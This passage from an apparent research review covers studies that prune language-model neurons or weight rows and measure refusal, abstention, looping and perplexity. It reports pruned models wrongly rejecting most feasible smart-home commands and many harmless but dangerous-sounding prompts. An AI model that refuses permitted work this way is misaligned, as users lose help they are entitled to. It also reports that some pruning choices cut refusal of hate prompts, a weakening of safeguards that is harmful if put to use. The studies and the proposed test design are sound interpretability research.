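2. Compare the resulting activity with stored averages for harmful and harmless prompts.
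3. If it is closer to the harmful average by a set margin, reserve places for the channels that were most active on harmful prompts, up to 30% of all channels.
4. Fill the remaining places with the channels that score highest on a mix of activation and weight size, then run the full input through the pruned model.

In an MLP block, each of these channels is a neuron, but the method also prunes attention blocks. The researchers measured refusals on prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes attempts to get around refusals. With 30% of the channels removed, the refusal rates were:

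| Model | Random pruning | Probe pruning | Alignment-aware pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 32% | 38% | 57% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 29% | 38% | 43% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 23% | 27% | 37% |

For the same amount of computation, the refusal rate was up to 50% higher than with probe pruning. Some channels that the ordinary score would discard therefore help the model refuse. These channels don't necessarily fire rarely, because a channel that is highly active on every prompt would also rank near the top for harmful prompts.

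Ordinary probe pruning preserved more refusals than random pruning in all three models. This is evidence against the idea that the quietest neurons produce refusals, because removing low-scoring channels should then have reduced refusals more than removing random ones. The evidence is not decisive, since the scores partly reflect activity on the current prompt, and a channel that is usually inactive could score highly during a harmful request and be kept.

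Heavy pruning can make a model refuse more commands that it could carry out. In *What Breaks Under Pruning in Smart Homes, and When?*, Zhang, Lange and colleagues (2026) pruned Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and then retrained it to control household devices. Without pruning, the retrained model rejected 7.7% of the commands it could have carried out. When a method called FLAP had removed half of the prunable structure before retraining, the model rejected 80.8%.

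The same pruned model correctly declined 99.9% of impossible commands, so a test containing only those would have made it look excellent. The researchers suggest that rejecting a command is easier than naming the right device and setting. Declining impossible commands is closer to abstention than to refusing harmful requests, but the hypothesis predicts the opposite result for both. FLAP removes channels whose activations fluctuate little, which could include both neurons that rarely fire and neurons whose activation is steadily high.

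### Pruning models built for mathematics and code

Siam, Tausif-Ul-Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of Pruning*, studied four Qwen2.5 models specialised in mathematics or programming. They compared each neuron's mean absolute activation on the model's own task with its activation on "distractor" text, which consisted of reading-comprehension questions and everyday conversations:

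$$S = \frac{\mu_{\text{task}} - \mu_{\text{distractor}}}{\sigma}.$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the neuron's activity across all prompts. The researchers removed the neurons with the lowest scores and counted how often the model fell into an endless loop. These are the results for the two 7-billion-parameter models:

| Neurons removed | Mathematics, correct | Mathematics, loops | Code, correct | Code, loops |
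|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 94.5% | 0.5% | 85.4% | 0% |
| 10% | 92.2% | 2.4% | 79.3% | 2.0% |
| 15% | 89.2% | 16.9% | 74.4% | 1.5% |
| 20% | 85.7% | 27.5% | 65.9% | 6.0% |
| 30% | 68.7% | 99.7% | 51.2% | 11.5% |
| 35% | 57.9% | 99.6% | 43.3% | 13.0% |

The researchers place a rough threshold at about 15–20% of neurons pruned, beyond which accuracy falls and loops increase sharply. However, the larger mathematics model lost accuracy fastest between 25% and 30%, while the 1.5-billion-parameter code model dropped from 62.8% to 47.6% accuracy with only 5% of its neurons pruned.

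With 30% of its neurons removed, the mathematics model still solved more than two-thirds of the problems but almost never ended its responses properly. It often gave the right answer and then repeated symbols indefinitely. A basic part of producing text failed while a specialised ability partly survived, the reverse of the predicted order. This may be because pruning by this score removes neurons that are more active in conversation and reading comprehension, some of which may help end a response.

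Siam and colleagues also removed neurons from the other end of the ranking. Accuracy on the main task fell to zero once they had removed about 10% of the most task-selective neurons, while performance on the distractor tasks stayed fairly stable. This is good evidence of specialisation, because general damage should have affected the distractor tasks too.

However, it provides little information about quiet neurons because the score, like contrastive selection, measures the difference in activity between two kinds of text, not the overall level of activity.

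### An audit of seven scores

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (Eswar, Seth and colleagues, July 2026) tested directly whether pruning scores identify parts that a model can do without. The study removed rows of weight matrices, where each row produces one number. In a SwiGLU block, zeroing either a neuron's gate row or its up row silences the neuron. The remaining rows belong to attention or to the matrix that writes the MLP block's output.

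The researchers ranked all the rows of a model together by seven scores:

- random numbers
- magnitude, the average size of the row's weights
- Wanda, which multiplies weights by the typical size of their inputs
- mean absolute activation
- integrated gradients
- layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which starts from the model's output and divides it among the units of each earlier layer in turn
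- a consensus score, which averages the ranks from integrated gradients and LRP.

They zeroed the lowest-ranked rows without any retraining. The table gives the resulting perplexity on Wikipedia text for Llama-3.1-8B, which was 10.6 before pruning:

| Score | Lowest 5% zeroed | Lowest 10% zeroed | Lowest 30% zeroed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 5,647 | 40,100 | 762,286 |
| Magnitude | 91,800 | 2,190,000 | 1,050,000 |
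| Wanda | 77,800 | 20,000 | 360,083 |
| Mean activation | 4,175 | 8,689 | 139,874 |
| LRP | 71 | 219 | 830 |
| Integrated gradients | 13.3 | 18.3 | 98 |
| Consensus | 12.6 | 16.2 | 66 |

The attribution-based scores were far better at finding dispensable rows, and this held at 30% pruning in all five models tested. Pruning that much with these scores still did considerable damage. With the consensus score, average accuracy on eight other tests fell from 67.1% to 39.2%.

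Low activity is not enough to make a row dispensable. Zeroing the least active 5% of rows made Llama-3.1-8B nearly useless, and was only slightly less harmful than zeroing a random 5%. With 30% zeroed, the model did worse than if it had guessed uniformly from its vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, which would give a perplexity of about 128,000.

The researchers also zeroed rows from the top of each ranking. Removing the most active 5% raised perplexity to 715,000, compared with 653,000 for the top 5% by integrated gradients. As a group, highly active rows are therefore crucial to ordinary text, which fits the second part of the two-group claim. But many of the less active rows are also necessary for fluent text.

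This is still an imperfect test of firing rate. Two-thirds of the rows in Llama-3.1-8B are gate or up rows, and the activation score uses each row's own output, which for a gate row is the value before Swish. A gate input of −5 therefore counts as strong activity, although Swish turns it into about −0.03, so some neurons that almost never fire could rank among the most active. The damage also grows quickly because zeroing either a neuron's gate row or its up row silences it. Zeroing a random 30% of rows silences about 51% of neurons.

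Ranking all layers together also makes much of a score's success depend on which layers it prunes. As a control, the researchers removed as many rows from each layer as LRP did, but chose them at random within the layer. With 30% removed, perplexity was 459, lower than the 830 for LRP's own choice. The same control for integrated gradients gave 1,301, compared with 98 for the method's own choice. Both controls did far better than random choices from the whole model. Mean activation may fail partly because of which layers it prunes, even if quiet neurons within a layer are less important than active ones.

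#### When quiet rows were dispensable

In Gemma-3-12B, zeroing the 10% of rows with the lowest activation scores left perplexity unchanged at 19.0, while zeroing the 10% with the lowest consensus scores raised it to 46. When the activation score was used to zero 15% of rows, perplexity rose to 680, and at 20% the model collapsed.

One possible explanation is that Gemma-3-12B also accepts images. The study counts 499 weight matrices in this model but only 38 blocks, which would account for 266 matrices at seven per block. If some of the others process images, they would be unused on Wikipedia text, and removing them could leave the model unable to describe a photograph without raising its perplexity.

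The calibration sample was also small, at most 16,384 tokens from 128 Wikipedia passages, so neurons that fire very rarely would probably have seemed dead.

Replacing the Wikipedia passages with C4 web text changed few of the rows selected by mean activation. At 30%, the two selections overlapped by 94%. Rankings based on 8 and 128 passages were also almost identical. This stability did not make the selected rows any safer to remove. Neither corpus focuses on harmful requests, so these results don't show that the ranking would stay the same on such requests.

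### Creating refusals by removing rows

Eswar and colleagues then used the same intervention to make instruction-tuned models refuse more harmful requests. For matched harmful and harmless prompts, they calculated how much each row pushed the first word of the answer towards compliance, such as "Sure", rather than refusal. With $r_i$ as the row's importance to ordinary text prediction, its score was

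$$S_i = C_i^{\text{harmful}} - C_i^{\text{harmless}} - \lambda r_i,$$

where $C_i$ is the row's rank within its layer for promoting compliance. The last term, weighted by $\lambda$, protects rows that matter for ordinary text. The researchers zeroed the rows with the highest scores and compared the results with random rows from the same layers. For Llama-3.1-8B and rows chosen with LRP, the refusal rates on harmful prompts were:

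| Topic | Rows zeroed | Selected rows | Random rows, same layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 2% | 81.4% | 27.4% |
| Crime | 2% | 92.6% | 26.4% |
| Adult content | 1% | 49.8% | 4.3% |
| Medical | 10% | 76.8% | 0.3% |
| Legal | 10% | 56.0% | 0.5% |

The intact model refused 48.8% of the hate prompts and 2.4% of the legal ones. The control shows that the individual rows matter, not only the layers they come from. For each topic, the researchers reported the best of 36 combinations of $\lambda$ and the number of rows, so the rates for the selected rows are somewhat optimistic.

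The edited model rarely refused the harmless prompts matched to these topics. But on a harder test with harmless questions that sound dangerous, wrongful refusals rose from about 30% to between 57% and 88%, depending on the topic and the attribution method. Accuracy on mathematics problems, which started at 51%, fell by 22–34 percentage points after the edits for hate and crime, and to zero after the medical and legal edits.

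Removing rows that favour compliance can make a model refuse more. An change in refusal after pruning therefore doesn't show that the pruned neurons produced refusals, and a loss of refusal can also come from damage elsewhere. The top 1% of rows ranked by LRP and the top 1% ranked by integrated gradients overlapped by only 3–6%, yet removing either set increased refusal, so the effect doesn't depend on one unique set of rows. Safety neurons show similar redundancy.

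Choosing rows by high mean activation had the opposite effect, lowering the refusal rate on hate prompts from 48.8% to 12.4% while leaving ordinary text prediction largely intact. The researchers think that some of these rows support refusal without being specific to it. At least some highly active rows therefore seem to matter more for refusal than for ordinary text, which contradicts the idea that active units handle fluency and quiet ones handle refusal.

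### Separating firing rate from difficulty

If a future study removed the least active neurons and found that rare facts failed before grammar, this wouldn't show that those neurons store rare facts. A model may recall an obscure fact by a narrow margin and get common grammar right by a wide one, so almost any damage would destroy the fact first.

A fair test would compare quiet neurons with active ones from the same layers. The researcher would measure firing rates on a corpus that includes conversations, harmful requests and questions about obscure subjects, then remove each group separately, adjusting the group sizes until both removals raised perplexity equally. Kong and colleagues also matched perplexity in their study of grammar.

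If $F$ is the percentage of previously correct responses that fail, the quantity of interest is

$$D = \big(F^{\text{quiet}}_{\text{specific}} - F^{\text{quiet}}_{\text{fluency}}\big) - \big(F^{\text{active}}_{\text{specific}} - F^{\text{active}}_{\text{fluency}}\big).$$

Suppose removing quiet neurons made 30% of rare facts and 2% of grammar items fail. If removing active neurons made 28% and 3% fail, $D$ would be only 3 points, and difficulty would explain nearly all of the gap between rare facts and grammar. If removing active neurons instead made 5% of rare facts and 25% of grammar items fail, $D$ would be 48 points, which would strongly support the hypothesis.

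The test items should also be equally fragile. To find such items, researchers could add random noise to all neurons and choose facts, refusals and grammar items that fail at about the same noise level. This would be better than matching items by the intact model's accuracy. In the smart-home study, simple commands and impossible ones had similar accuracy before pruning, but accuracy on simple commands fell faster.

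The refusal items would need harmless requests alongside the harmful ones, so that a model that rejects everything doesn't appear to have kept its ability to refuse. Similarly, the abstention items would need questions that the intact model can answer. Pruning random groups of neurons from the same layers, also matched for perplexity, would show how much $D$ varies by chance.
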